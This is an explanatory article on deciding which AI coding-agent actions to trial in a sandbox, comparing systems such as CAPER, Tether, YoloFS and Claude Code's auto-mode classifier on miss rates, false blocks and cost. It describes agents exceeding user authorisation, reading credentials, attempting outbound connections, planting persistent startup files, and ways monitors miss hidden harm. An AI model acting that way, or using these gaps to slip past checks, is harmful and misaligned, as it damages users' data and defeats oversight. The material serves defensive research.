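# Deciding which AI agent actions to test in a sandbox when time and compute are limited

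## What execution-based checking is and why it is rationed

Execution-based checking is a way of supervising AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer by editing files, running commands and calling outside services. A checking system runs the agent's proposed step in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system the agent works on, and observes the result. The alternative is to judge the step by reading its text, which doesn't require a sandbox, but the text of a command can leave out most of what the command does. Running the step shows more but takes more time and computing power. An agent may take hundreds of steps on one request, so an operator with limited time and machines has to choose which steps to run in the sandbox.

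### The agent loop

Agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI. The agent program sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running `ls` to list files. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the output to the earlier text, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

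Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, includes a short example. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the test suite and gets three failures, opens the two relevant files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. This involves five actions, where an action is one step that an agent asks to take on a system.

The model only produces text. The software around it, which *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, executes the actions the model requests. A check can therefore happen before the harness executes an action, after execution but before the model's next reply, or after the session ends, using the log.

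Claude Code lets operators attach their own code, called hooks, to run before or after a tool call. A hook that runs before the call can allow it, deny it, ask the user, or defer it, which ends the turn so that the operator's program can resume the call later. Anthropic says that if several hooks return different decisions, a denial overrides the rest. A hook that runs after the call can rewrite the output before the model reads it, or add a note to it, but it can't stop the command, which has already run.

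### Judging by text and judging by effects

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to introduce CAPER, a system that runs shell commands before approving them. A user asks a coding agent to remove the build artifacts, which the compiler can regenerate, and then recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The first `make` runs the commands listed under "clean" in a project file called the Makefile; if they succeed, the second `make` rebuilds the project. The example has two workspaces whose "clean" entries differ, so the same command deletes only the `build/` directory in one, but in the other it deletes `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`, which holds the project's history.

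A text-based check evaluates the request, the command or the transcript without running anything. The simplest kind looks for a pattern. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* includes a sample script that denies any shell command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The script would stop an agent from deleting a temporary build directory, even though the user may well want it deleted. It would not block `make clean && make` in either workspace, because the deletion command is in the Makefile.

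Other text-based checks use a language model. Claude Code's "auto mode" sends shell commands to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the system removes the agent's commentary and the outputs of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action, and it keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file. It also means that the classifier would not see the Makefile's contents even if the agent had just printed them. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the repository, such as whether it has uncommitted work that a command could discard. A text-based check could read the Makefile itself, but it would still have to predict what `make` will do with it.

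An execution-based check runs the action, or tests of its result, in isolation and judges the effects it observes. In the example, it would find `src/` and `.git/` missing after the run in one workspace and present in the other. The check also has to compare these effects with the user's request because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a user can ask for certain files to be deleted in one task, and the same deletion can be harmful in another.

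### Tests, trial runs and replays

Execution-based checks come in three forms, and they answer somewhat different questions.

One form of execution-based checking is to run the project's tests on a change. Most software projects have tests, small programs that call the code and compare the result with what the developers expect. In Anthropic's example of the failing tests, the agent reruns them after its own edit, and no separate checker looks at the result. An independent checker could run the same tests on a copy of the project and accept the edit only if they pass. However, tests check the program, not the machine around it. After the destructive `make clean`, the rebuild and the tests would fail because the source code would be missing. If the Makefile had deleted only `.git/`, every test could still pass even though the project's history was gone.

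Pre-execution means running the action itself in a sandbox before accepting its effects. CAPER first takes a snapshot, a saved copy of the state of the agent's container (the sealed-off environment that holds the project and its tools). It runs the command there while a tracing tool records which files and network connections the command touches, and it withholds the output from the agent. A second model then reads a short report of the effects alongside the user's request. If that model approves, work continues from the state the command left behind, so the command runs only once. If it refuses, CAPER discards the altered container, starts a fresh one from the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. Restoring the saved state is called rollback.

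*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) follows much the same order of events but replaces the judging model with formal rules. In its running example, an agent uploads a status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then issues the identical upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second because it has tracked the confidential data into the file. The same command can therefore have different effects within a single session, as well as in different workspaces as in the Makefile example.

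Replay re-runs an agent's recorded actions. If a developer finds that `src/` vanished during a long session, she can restore an earlier state in a sandbox and re-run the recorded commands one by one until the directory disappears. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agent state, can provide that earlier state because it can save files and running processes between tool calls, either after each call or after several. Saving less often means more commands to re-run. Replay also assumes that a command does the same thing each time, which may not hold for a tool whose effects depend on the time, chance or its environment. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own method.

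### Holding an action back or checking it afterwards

CAPER and Tether keep a command's effects from becoming final until the check is over, so a destructive `make clean && make` can be refused before the repository is lost. Other checks examine the result later, while the agent carries on. For example, Claude Code's asynchronous hooks let the agent continue immediately. Anthropic recommends them only for side effects such as logging, because they cannot block anything.

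Wu and colleagues compared the two arrangements by testing their system, CAPER, against YoloFS, which stages an agent's file changes and shows the agent a summary after each command so that it can undo its mistakes. They used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool also deletes or overwrites a file that the user never mentioned. With YoloFS, the agent reverted something in 66 runs, 3 of which ended in harm, and reverted nothing in the other 36, 33 of which ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the YoloFS runs did damage, compared with 6.9% when CAPER was the gate inside the same agent program. With CAPER, the agent also finished the job without harm in 40.2% of tasks, compared with 22.5% with YoloFS. The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS, because the experiment left out a step in its design where a person reviews the accumulated changes before they reach the real files. But it does show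 that an agent that has just run a harmful command can't be relied on to decide whether to undo it.

Rollback restores files inside the sandbox, but it cannot recall a password that the command has sent to an outside server. CAPER therefore switches off outbound network access during the trial run and reports attempts to use it, while Tether intercepts network requests and forwards them only after approval. The command's output also needs care, because if it contains a secret and the agent reads it, restoring the files does not remove the secret from the model's prompt.

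A check that holds actions back also needs a rule for what happens when the check itself fails. In Claude Code, a pre-call hook that exceeds its time limit blocks the call, but if the hook crashes, the call goes on to the ordinary permission process unless the operator has chosen the stricter setting.

### Two kinds of error

The miss rate of a check is the share of harmful actions that it allows, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Either rate is of little use alone, because a check that allows everything has a false-block rate of zero and a check that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. In the experiment with the 102 harmful tools, Wu and colleagues gave each task a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that reads only text, blocked none of the twins and none of the harmful commands, so its false-block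 rate was zero but its miss rate was 100%.

The two Makefiles are a pair of this kind. A check that is given only the command `make clean && make` must return the same result in both workspaces, so it either allows the destructive run or, if made stricter, blocks the harmless one.

Anthropic's tests of auto mode on real actions show a trade-off between missing unauthorised actions and blocking ordinary ones. The tests used 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. The classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks the actions that the first stage flags. Adding it reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions, so two or three more or fewer misses would change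 it noticeably.

The two false-block rates also cannot be compared directly, because Anthropic's is per action and Wu and colleagues' is per task. Wu and colleagues count a harmless task as falsely blocked if the check ever blocked the command that completes it. If errors were independent, a per-action rate of 0.4% would produce at least one false block in more than half of 200-action sessions.

### Why not run everything

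For each action there are five decisions open:

- allow it to run at once
- run it in a sandbox and decide on the effects
- ask a trusted model, often weaker than the agent, whose judgement the operator is willing to rely on
- ask a person
- block it

A control protocol is the rule that chooses among them. Auto mode is a protocol that uses no sandbox runs. It allows file reads and searches without checking them, as well as edits inside the project, which a developer can review through version control. It sends shell commands and web requests to the classifier, and a person takes over after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. CAPER is near the other extreme and does a trial run of every shell command.

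CAPER's approach looks practical on the small projects of a benchmark, where the sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command. On larger projects, time and machine capacity are scarce. The agent usually needs the output of one action to choose the next, so it has to wait while a check holds that action back. Each run also uses memory, processor time and storage for a snapshot, and many agents may be sharing the same machines.

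The third is the attention of the people who review actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this proves little by itself because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. The same article gives stronger evidence from a controlled study, in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where a single prompt asked for permission to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated alternative. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that unnecessary prompts make reviewers less likely to catch a dangerous action later.

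A sandbox run adds almost nothing for a command that lists the files in a directory, but it adds a great deal for `make clean && make`, where even a careful reading of the command can't tell the two workspaces apart. Many commands fall between these cases, and whether to run them depends first on how much a run would reveal beyond what a text-based check already shows.

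## What a sandbox run reveals that the command does not

A sandbox run reveals little unless something records what the command does. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an ordinary shell tool for agents, which returns the command's printed output, its error messages and an exit code that signals success or failure. The tool doesn't record which files the command touched, and its description suggests running `git status` afterwards to find out. `git status` lists changed files in the repository, but it omits files that git is set to ignore, files elsewhere on the machine, and files that were only read.

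### How CAPER collects its evidence

CAPER records a command's effects at the operating-system level. In one run recorded by Wu and colleagues, an agent proposes `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a command whose name suggests it checks the packages the project depends on. The script came with the repository, and nothing in the user's request or the command looks suspicious.

After taking its snapshot, CAPER runs the script in a container with no network access and with limits on memory and the number of processes. It runs the script under `strace`, a tool that logs system calls, which are requests to the operating system. Programs use system calls to open files, start other programs and connect to servers, so the log shows how the script interacts with the rest of the machine, whatever language the script uses. The log also covers any programs the script starts. In this run it came to 165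 KB.

Most entries in such a log are routine, like loading libraries and checking language settings. CAPER measures this background activity once, when the container starts, and subtracts it. It then builds an effects report from what remains, covering lasting file changes, attempted network connections, and printed output. CAPER finds the file changes by comparing the workspace before and after the run, and it includes the changed lines for small text files. For output and connections, it lists the files that the same process had already read, because the data could have come from them. The report also includes reads of password and key files, even if nothing follows them. CAPER aims to keep the report to 4 KB and never exceeds 8 KB. If it has to drop details, it states how many events it left out.

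The 3.4 KB report on the dependency script showed that the script had printed 165 bytes, changed no files, and read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and access keys. The script had also tried to connect to outside addresses, but the sandbox blocked the connections.

The model that allows or blocks the command (the approver) receives this report, the user's request, the command itself and the session history. Its instructions are to judge whether the effects fit the task, whether the command read credentials or weakened a security control, whether it set up something to run later, and how uncertain the evidence is. They also include a warning that a report with no network or credential activity doesn't prove that a command is safe. Here the approver blocked the script because a dependency check doesn't need credentials or outside connections.

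After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to try the same operation another way. In another recorded case, a user asked for a database migration through `make migrate`, a command that also deletes three tables. The report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then read the migration script, backed up the database and ran only that script, which left the tables intact.

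### Results against other systems

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks. The broader one is SABER, for which Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, built 716 tasks in realistic project workspaces. Each task contains a hazard from one of three sources:

- an instruction that someone has planted in a project file or a tool's output
- a choice between careful and careless ways of doing a reasonable job, such as changing one table or resetting the whole database
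- a request that sounds reasonable until the agent looks at the workspace, for instance because the database turns out to be the live one

The benchmark scores a run by the commands the agent executed, the changes they left behind, and what the agent wrote.

Wu and colleagues tested each system with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, running each of the 682 tasks that need only a shell once. Without any approval step, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The rate was 14.8% to 21.2% with the six existing systems and 6.7% with CAPER. Chance is unlikely to explain CAPER's lead, because its 95% confidence interval is 5.0% to 9.1%, while the interval for the best of the others, Claude Code's auto mode, is 12.2% to 18.0%. Wu and colleagues also corrected SABER's scoring rules, which had made mistakes such as counting a search for the word `scp` as a use of the file-copying program of that name. CAPER's lead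 doesn't depend on this correction, since its rate under the original rules was 9.0%, against 16.0% to 23.4% for the others.

Harm was lower under CAPER, but the share of tasks that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%. The share that it declined or paused in time rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. CAPER blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks. SABER can't show how many of those blocks were necessary, because every task in it contains a hazard.

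YoloFS-Ext, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, can show what a sandbox run reveals that the command does not. It contains 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless counterpart. They built it from 13 small projects by rewriting the tool that each user request names. They hid the damage in four ways: in a readable script, behind a Makefile, behind a Makefile and a chain of two scripts, and in a compiled program with its source code removed.

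CAPER blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the identical command in one of the harmless twins (1.0%). The systems that judge by text couldn't distinguish the dangerous tasks from their twins. TS-Guard, a model that scores proposed tool calls for risk, blocked 8.8% of the commands in each group, and gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier from OpenAI, blocked 14.7% of the harmful commands and 15.7% of the harmless ones. Under CAPER, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, against 35.3% to 94.1% under the other systems. Wu and colleagues designed these tasks so that the command text would hide the harm. The results therefore show how much a run can reveal in such cases, but not how often those cases occur in ordinary work.

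The SABER results suggest that evidence from a sandbox run helps against some types of harm more than others. The closest comparison is between Claude Code's auto mode and a version of CAPER that replaces auto mode's classifier, with the same agent and approver model. Information leaks fell from 18.5% to 2.2% of the relevant tasks, and tampering with code fell from 17.5% to 8.8%. But the rates rose slightly for data destruction (13.0% to 18.2%), privilege escalation, where an agent gains more access than it should have (8.6% to 11.4%), and persistence, where a command leaves something behind that keeps running or starts again later (16.7% to 18.5%). These increases amount to about four tasks, two tasks and one task, so they are not evidence that CAPER makes matters worse, but they show no benefit either. CAPER may not help with databases because it shows changed lines only for small text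 files, so damage inside a database may appear only as a change in file size.

### Observed and predicted effects

A sandbox run is worth the time and compute only if its evidence improves the approver's decision, and a capable approver might decide just as well by reading the code and predicting what it will do. Wu and colleagues tested this by varying what the approver read about the same 204 tasks.

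| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session history and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Weaker approver, session history and command | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker approver, with observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

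A model predicted each command's effects by reading the command and the files it refers to, following references up to three levels deep. Predicted effects reduced harm at least as much as observed effects did (the gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks). However, the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. This was partly because the predictor couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every harmless twin that used one. But it also blocked 46.2% of the harmless twins that used a single script, which the predictor could read in full. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that remains after a prediction. On this benchmark, then, running commands mainly helped the approver allow harmless ones. A cautious approver can stop most hidden damage without a run, but only by blocking more than half of the harmless commands too.

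The changed lines matter because they show when a file has been overwritten. Without them, the number of overwrite tasks that ended in harm rose from three to ten, while the deletion tasks hardly changed. The report lists a deleted file as missing either way, but without the changed lines it shows an overwritten file only as a change in size. Evidence can't replace the approver's judgement. In the rows for the weaker approver, seeing the observed effects made the model block far fewer harmless commands but did not reduce the harm.

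*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied prediction in more varied work, testing four agent models on digital office workflows and simulated household tasks. The study compared three settings. In the first, a "world model", a language model that forecasts the consequences of an action, examined each proposed action, and a gate sent risky ones back to the agent for revision. In the second, the agent could consult the forecasts but didn't have to. In the third, there were no forecasts.

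The compulsory check used 6.31 times as many tokens as running without forecasts on the digital workflows, and 3.15 times as many on the household tasks. (Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine the cost.) On the digital workflows, the compulsory check raised all four models' scores for following the rules by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but three of the four completed less of their work. On the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe fell for three of the four models. Optional forecasts lowered the safety score on digital workflows for two models. The results for a compulsory check on computer work are therefore less discouraging than the paper's title suggests, but they don't show a consistent gain.

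Zhao and colleagues also ran each proposed action in a separate sandbox, instead of forecasting its outcome, and checked the real outcome against the rules. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent on the digital workflows, the safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 with forecasts and 76.8 with neither. Violations still occurred later in the same sessions, because checking one action doesn't ensure that the agent considers the result when it chooses the next ones.

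This result looks weaker for sandbox runs than Wu and colleagues', but differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. In the digital workflows, the agent mostly calls tools whose effects are clear from their arguments, so a forecast can be nearly as informative as a run. In YoloFS-Ext, the effects depend on code that isn't visible in the command. Zhao and colleagues' safety scores also need to be read alongside task completion, because an agent that does very little breaks few rules. When they reversed every forecast, so that safe actions looked risky and risky ones safe, the safety score rose to 90.1 while task completion fell to 13.7.

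### Leaving the evidence to the agent

YoloFS is a file system that also records file changes, but it shows them to the agent that proposed the command. Zhong, Liao and colleagues designed it after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). In 68% of the reports that mention how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The researchers concluded that agents can't reliably tell what their own commands do.

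In Zhong and colleagues' own test, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, and only the user's final review could have caught them. Wu and colleagues' larger test had similar results, with about a third of the runs ending in harm.

On SABER, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 19.7% with no approval at all. Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials that the agent had already sent, which no rollback can recall. That fits the rise in harmful outbound connections from 9.6% to 19.2%, but it doesn't explain why information leaks fell slightly, or why file-system destruction rose from 14.9% to 27.7% when YoloFS can restore deleted files. Going by the percentages, the overall difference is about nine tasks out of 580, and the two sets of runs used different agent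 programs. It is safer to conclude that YoloFS gave no measurable protection on SABER when only the agent reviewed the changes. The experiment left out both the user's final review and YoloFS's option to refuse access to sensitive files.

The timing of the decision matters as well as the choice of judge. CAPER decides before a command's effects become final, so an agent that misunderstands what it has done can't build further work on the damage.

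### Checking effects against a formal policy

Tether replaces the approving model with fixed rules. This removes one source of error, because a model can judge the same evidence differently from one time to the next. Tether runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system, so changes go into the layer, not the original files. A local proxy, a program between the command and the network, holds outgoing requests. Tether then translates the log of system calls into a sequence drawn from eleven standard actions, such as reading, copying, deleting and uploading.

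Every file carries a label for how confidential it is (public, internal, sensitive or secret) and one for whether its content is trusted. The agent's working memory has labels as well. The notation in Sistla and colleagues' paper writes σ(f) for the label of file f, T for the label of the agent's memory, and ⊔ for an operation that combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either. The main rules, slightly simplified, are these:

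- When the agent reads f, T becomes T ⊔ σ(f).
- When the agent writes to g from memory, σ(g) becomes σ(g) ⊔ T.
- When a command copies f to g, σ(g) becomes σ(f), and T stays the same.
- An upload of f to an outside site may go ahead only if T ⊔ σ(f) is public or the site is on an approved list.

In the status report example, copying the confidential inventory over the report changes the report's label from public to sensitive, so the upload rule denies the second upload. The rule would still deny the upload if the agent had moved the data through ten temporary files, because each copy inherits the label. If any rule denies any of a command's effects, Tether discards the layer and drops the held requests.

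Because the rules are formal, Sistla and colleagues could use Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to prove properties of their policy, such as that no permitted sequence of actions sends secret data to an outside host. The proofs assume that Tether has translated the system calls correctly. Where the log is ambiguous, Tether uses the most cautious interpretation, so if a script reads one file and later writes another, the second takes on the label of the first even if their contents are unrelated.

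On two sets of recorded agent sessions, Tether stopped all 344 harmful ones and wrongly stopped 4.7% of the 1,590 harmless ones. Seventeen of the 74 false blocks came from commands such as `grep -r`, which searches every file in a directory and so opens the secret ones too. The perfect score covers only sessions in which every action ran in the foreground and had effects Tether could model. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by running it on benchmark sessions, so new tasks would probably produce more errors. They found that 28.2% of the sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other needed a judgement about content that no rule about the movement of data can make, such as whether an edit to a file the agent may change adds harmful code.

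### Limits of the evidence and partial remedies

A sandbox can show only the effects that it contains. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) lists files, networks, other processes, devices and various system calls among the things a shell script can affect, but the tool it describes, which runs a script repeatedly while a programmer edits it, simulates only the changes to files. CAPER cuts off the network, so a command that needs a reply fails during the trial. Wu and colleagues suggest a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder. This lets the program continue, but anything it does next depends on an invented reply. They also suggest allowing access to sites that supply software packages, because a rollback can remove whatever the command downloads into the container. Neither remedy helps with a request that changes something on a remote server, since the approver can see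 the request but not what the server would do with it.

Some harm comes after the run has finished. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) gives the example of startup files and hooks, which an agent can write inside the sandbox but which later run outside it. A trial run shows that the command wrote such a file, but the approver still has to read the file to judge it, as in a text-based check. CAPER will observe the planted code running only if a later shell command runs it while the agent is still working under CAPER. The persistence results on SABER suggest that this gap matters in practice.

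Harm can also build up over several commands, none of which looks wrong alone. Tether's labels cover one form of this, the movement of confidential or untrusted data. CAPER's approver reads the session history, with long outputs cut short, and has to work out for itself how the commands combine. Users can also compare the workspace with its state at the start of the session before they accept the work, as they do in YoloFS's final review. This can reveal a series of small changes that add up to something harmful, but it comes too late to stop anything that has already left the machine.

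A trial run shows only what a command did once, and a second run may turn out differently. CAPER reduces this problem by keeping the state that the run produced, so the effects the approver read about are the ones that remain. A system that discards the trial and repeats the command on the real machine provides less assurance, because the repeat may differ from the trial, as with replay. The same applies to any program that an agent approves once and runs again later. A program may also behave differently during a test, so an uneventful run is weaker evidence about a program from an unknown source than about one that the project's developers wrote.

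The sandbox itself can alter what a program does, so a failure there may come from the sandbox rather than the command. *Readie* (2026) describes a sandbox service that saves time by restoring snapshots in which common Python packages are already loaded. Some packages modify others when they load, so a program can end up running modified code even if it never loaded the package that made the changes. Leaving such packages out of the snapshot and loading them only on request avoids this. Restrictions can also cause failures. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, 41 reports involve sandboxes that were poorly suited to the work, including some that blocked test suites, builds or access to graphics processors.

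A single run of a test suite can also mislead, because flaky tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, for instance because they depend on timing or on the order in which tests run. Suppose a project has 20 such tests, each of which fails 1% of the time even when the code is correct. If the failures are independent, at least one test will fail in 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of runs, so a check that requires every test to pass will reject about 18% of harmless edits. Allowing each test up to three attempts reduces the chance of a false failure in any one test to one in a million. But if an edit introduces a real fault that makes a test fail half the time, the test will pass at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time, and the check will accept the edit. Running the failing test several times on both the edited code and the earlier snapshot is more informative, though it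 multiplies the number of runs. If the test fails about as often on both, the edit is probably not the cause.

### Which actions gain from a run

A sandbox run helps most with commands that start other code, such as project scripts, build targets, package installers and compiled tools. Their effects depend on code and files that don't appear in the command, and even an approver with a model's forecast blocked many of the harmless ones.

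A sandbox run also helps with commands whose targets are set only when the shell expands them, such as deletions that use wildcards or variables. One report in Zhong and colleagues' collection describes an agent that tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell expands `~` to the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. A sandbox run would have listed the missing files before the deletion became final.

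Sandboxing a command that reads an ordinary project file or lists a directory reveals little, because the command shows what will happen and changes nothing. Trying out an edit made through an agent's editing tool also reveals little, since the tool call contains the new text. CAPER therefore doesn't try out these edits. Running the project's tests on the edited code can still reveal a fault, but the edit itself has no further effects to observe.

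How much a run reveals about database commands and background processes depends on the tools used to record it. A file-level comparison may show that a database has shrunk but not which rows are missing, so a useful trial would need to copy the database and compare its tables. `strace`, as Tether uses it, stops when the foreground command ends, so tracking a process that continues in the background requires monitoring the whole container.

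A sandbox run is least useful for sending an email, making a payment or deploying to a live service, because the effect that matters happens on someone else's machine. It can still help when a script assembles the request, because the sandbox can hold the request back and let the approver read its destination and contents. It adds no information when the agent has written out the whole request in its tool call, because the approver can already read both there.

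## What one check costs in time, memory and money

When an execution-based check keeps the state that the run produced, as CAPER does, its average time is

s + r + j + b·k

where s is the time for the snapshot and other fixed sandbox work, r is the time the action takes to run, j is the time for the judgement, k is the time for a rollback, and b is the share of actions that the check blocks. The rollback time is multiplied by b because only blocked actions need one. Since the action would have taken r without any check, the check itself adds s + j + b·k.

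### What CAPER adds to a command

Wu and colleagues timed each part of CAPER's overhead on the SABER benchmark. The median times were 347 ms to save the container, 134 ms to scan the workspace before and after the run, 14 ms for tracing and 15 ms to delete the snapshot after an approval. These add up to about 0.5 s for an allowed command. When CAPER blocks a command, it replaces the container instead of deleting the snapshot, which takes 972 ms and brings the total to about 1.5 s. CAPER blocked 23.7% of the commands in SABER, so the sandbox added roughly 0.7 s per command on average. In ordinary work, where few commands are dangerous, the average should be closer to 0.5 s.

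The judgement took much longer, with a median of 3.2 s. For an ordinary short command, the judge takes about six times as long as the sandbox. The effects report doesn't explain the delay, because the same model took 3.3 s without it. The report also cut the 95th percentile of judgement time from 11.4 s to 6.4 s, perhaps because the model had less to work out.

An operator who wants faster checks on short commands should therefore try to speed up the judge before the sandbox. Some other judges in the comparison were much faster, with median times of 0.64 s for gpt-oss-safeguard and 0.31 s for Qwen3Guard, which ran on a local graphics processor. With a judge that fast, the sandbox would become the slower part. However, these two judges read only text and missed most of the hidden damage, and Wu and colleagues didn't test them with effects reports. Fixed rules are faster than any model. CARE,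 which consults a model only when its rules can't settle a case, took about 10 ms or less for 95% of commands, but it also missed nearly all the hidden damage.

The approver also accounts for most of the model cost. A SABER task cost $0.019 with CAPER, $0.017 when the same approver judged without evidence, and $0.006 with no approver. The approver accounted for $0.0135 of the $0.019, or about $0.0013 for each of roughly ten approvals. The effects report added less than $0.0002 to each approval because it is short, with a median of 0.9 KB compared with 62.5 KB for the raw log. The agent in these tests was an inexpensive model, and the approver would be a smaller share of the total with a more expensive agent.

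These prices don't include the machine that runs the sandbox. If a sandbox costs $0.10 an hour (an assumed price), half a second costs about $0.00001. At that rate, the machine costs more than one approval only if a run lasts longer than 47 seconds.

### Keeping the run or repeating it

A system that discards every trial, instead of keeping the result as CAPER does, has to restore the state each time and then run the allowed actions again. Its average time is

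s + r + j + k + (1 − b)·r

which is longer by (1 − b)·(r + k). On SABER the median command ran for only 81 ms, so repeating it would cost little, and most of the extra second would go on restoring the container. For a ten-minute build, discarding the trial adds about ten minutes.

Zhong and colleagues observed that OpenAI's Codex first tries each command in its sandbox. If the sandbox blocks the command, Codex asks the user for permission and runs it again outside. On 112 simple file tasks, Codex averaged 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.0 for Claude Code.

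The system can keep the results of a sandbox run only if the command can finish in the sandbox. A `pip install` that fails for lack of network access has to run again with access. The sandbox must also hold the agent's actual workspace. If the check runs on a separate copy, the system must either repeat the command in the original workspace or copy the changes back.

A test suite is different because the checker needs only the result. Tests often leave behind caches and temporary files, which are usually not worth keeping. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that takes a snapshot before the tests, records the result and then restores the snapshot. Nothing has to run twice, and if the decision depends only on whether the tests pass, j is close to zero. But if the agent wouldn't otherwise have run the tests at that point, all of r is extra.

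### Saving and restoring a running system

CAPER's rollback restores files but not running programs. Restoring files is enough when each command finishes before the next one starts. If the agent has a debugger open, or a Python session with data loaded, the snapshot also needs to include memory. Otherwise the program may keep running with data in memory about files that no longer exist, or the agent may have to restart it.

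Dong and colleagues compared six ways of saving both files and memory. They used recorded sessions in which an agent repairs code by trying several routes and returning to earlier states. Each session had about 26 snapshots and 28 restores. The table gives average times.

| Method | What it does | Snapshot | Restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File copying and replay | Copies the original files, then re-runs earlier steps | 313 ms | 14.2 s |
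| Firecracker with disk snapshots | Saves changes to a virtual machine's memory and disk | 648 ms | 2.6 s |
| CRIU with file copying | Saves individual processes and copies changed files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Saves changes to a virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | Saves changes to a virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | Adds a file layer and a frozen copy of the process | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

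Copying the files takes 4% of replay's 14.2 s, restarting the agent's program and reloading its indexes takes 45%, and re-running the earlier actions takes 51%. With E2B, 61% of the restore time is spent waiting for the program inside the virtual machine to respond after the machine resumes. Dong and colleagues ran E2B and CubeSandbox on their own server, so times on a commercial service may differ. They also compared rivals with their own system, but the gap is far too large for small configuration differences to explain.

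DeltaBox is faster because it records only what changes. It keeps files in layers and allows writes only to the top one. To take a snapshot, it freezes that layer and adds an empty one above it. Later changes go into the new layer. When a program edits a large file, only the altered 4 KB blocks take up new space. To restore the snapshot, DeltaBox switches back to the earlier set of layers, which takes about 0.2 ms however old the snapshot is.

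DeltaBox saves and restores memory with `fork`, the Linux operation that duplicates a running process. The two copies share memory until one of them writes to it, when the operating system duplicates only the affected page. At each snapshot, DeltaBox forks the process and freezes the copy. To restore that snapshot, it forks the frozen copy. This saves a lot of work because an average step in these sessions changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

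Dong and colleagues also take the snapshot while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so the 10.8 ms doesn't delay the agent. With the same scheduling, a snapshot made with CRIU and file copying involved more than half a second of work but delayed the agent by only 91 ms on average. A checking system could also take its snapshots during this wait, since the state before an action is normally the state that the previous action left behind. It would have to make sure that no background process changes the workspace between the snapshot and the next action.

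DeltaBox was designed for search and training, which limits its use as a safety check. Its snapshots cover the files in the task's repository, but not files elsewhere in the virtual machine. If a command altered a startup file in the home directory, a rollback would leave the change in place. A checker built on DeltaBox would need to extend the snapshots to those files or prevent commands from writing to them. The frozen copies of the agent's process also take up memory, and memory use grew to 4.7 times its initial level within 28 snapshots when the system discarded none. A checker can avoid this growth by deleting each snapshot after its decision. If the agent's process has several threads or child processes, DeltaBox can't use the frozen copy and restores from a saved image instead. Restoring from an image took about 9 ms when the frozen copy was no longer available.

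*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) extends copying by `fork` to a whole running container, including its processes, files and internal network connections. It builds on gVisor, a program that imitates the Linux kernel and handles system calls itself, so it needs neither administrator rights nor a modified kernel. It also works on ordinary laptops and shared computing clusters, where users often can't install a kernel module like the one DeltaBox requires.

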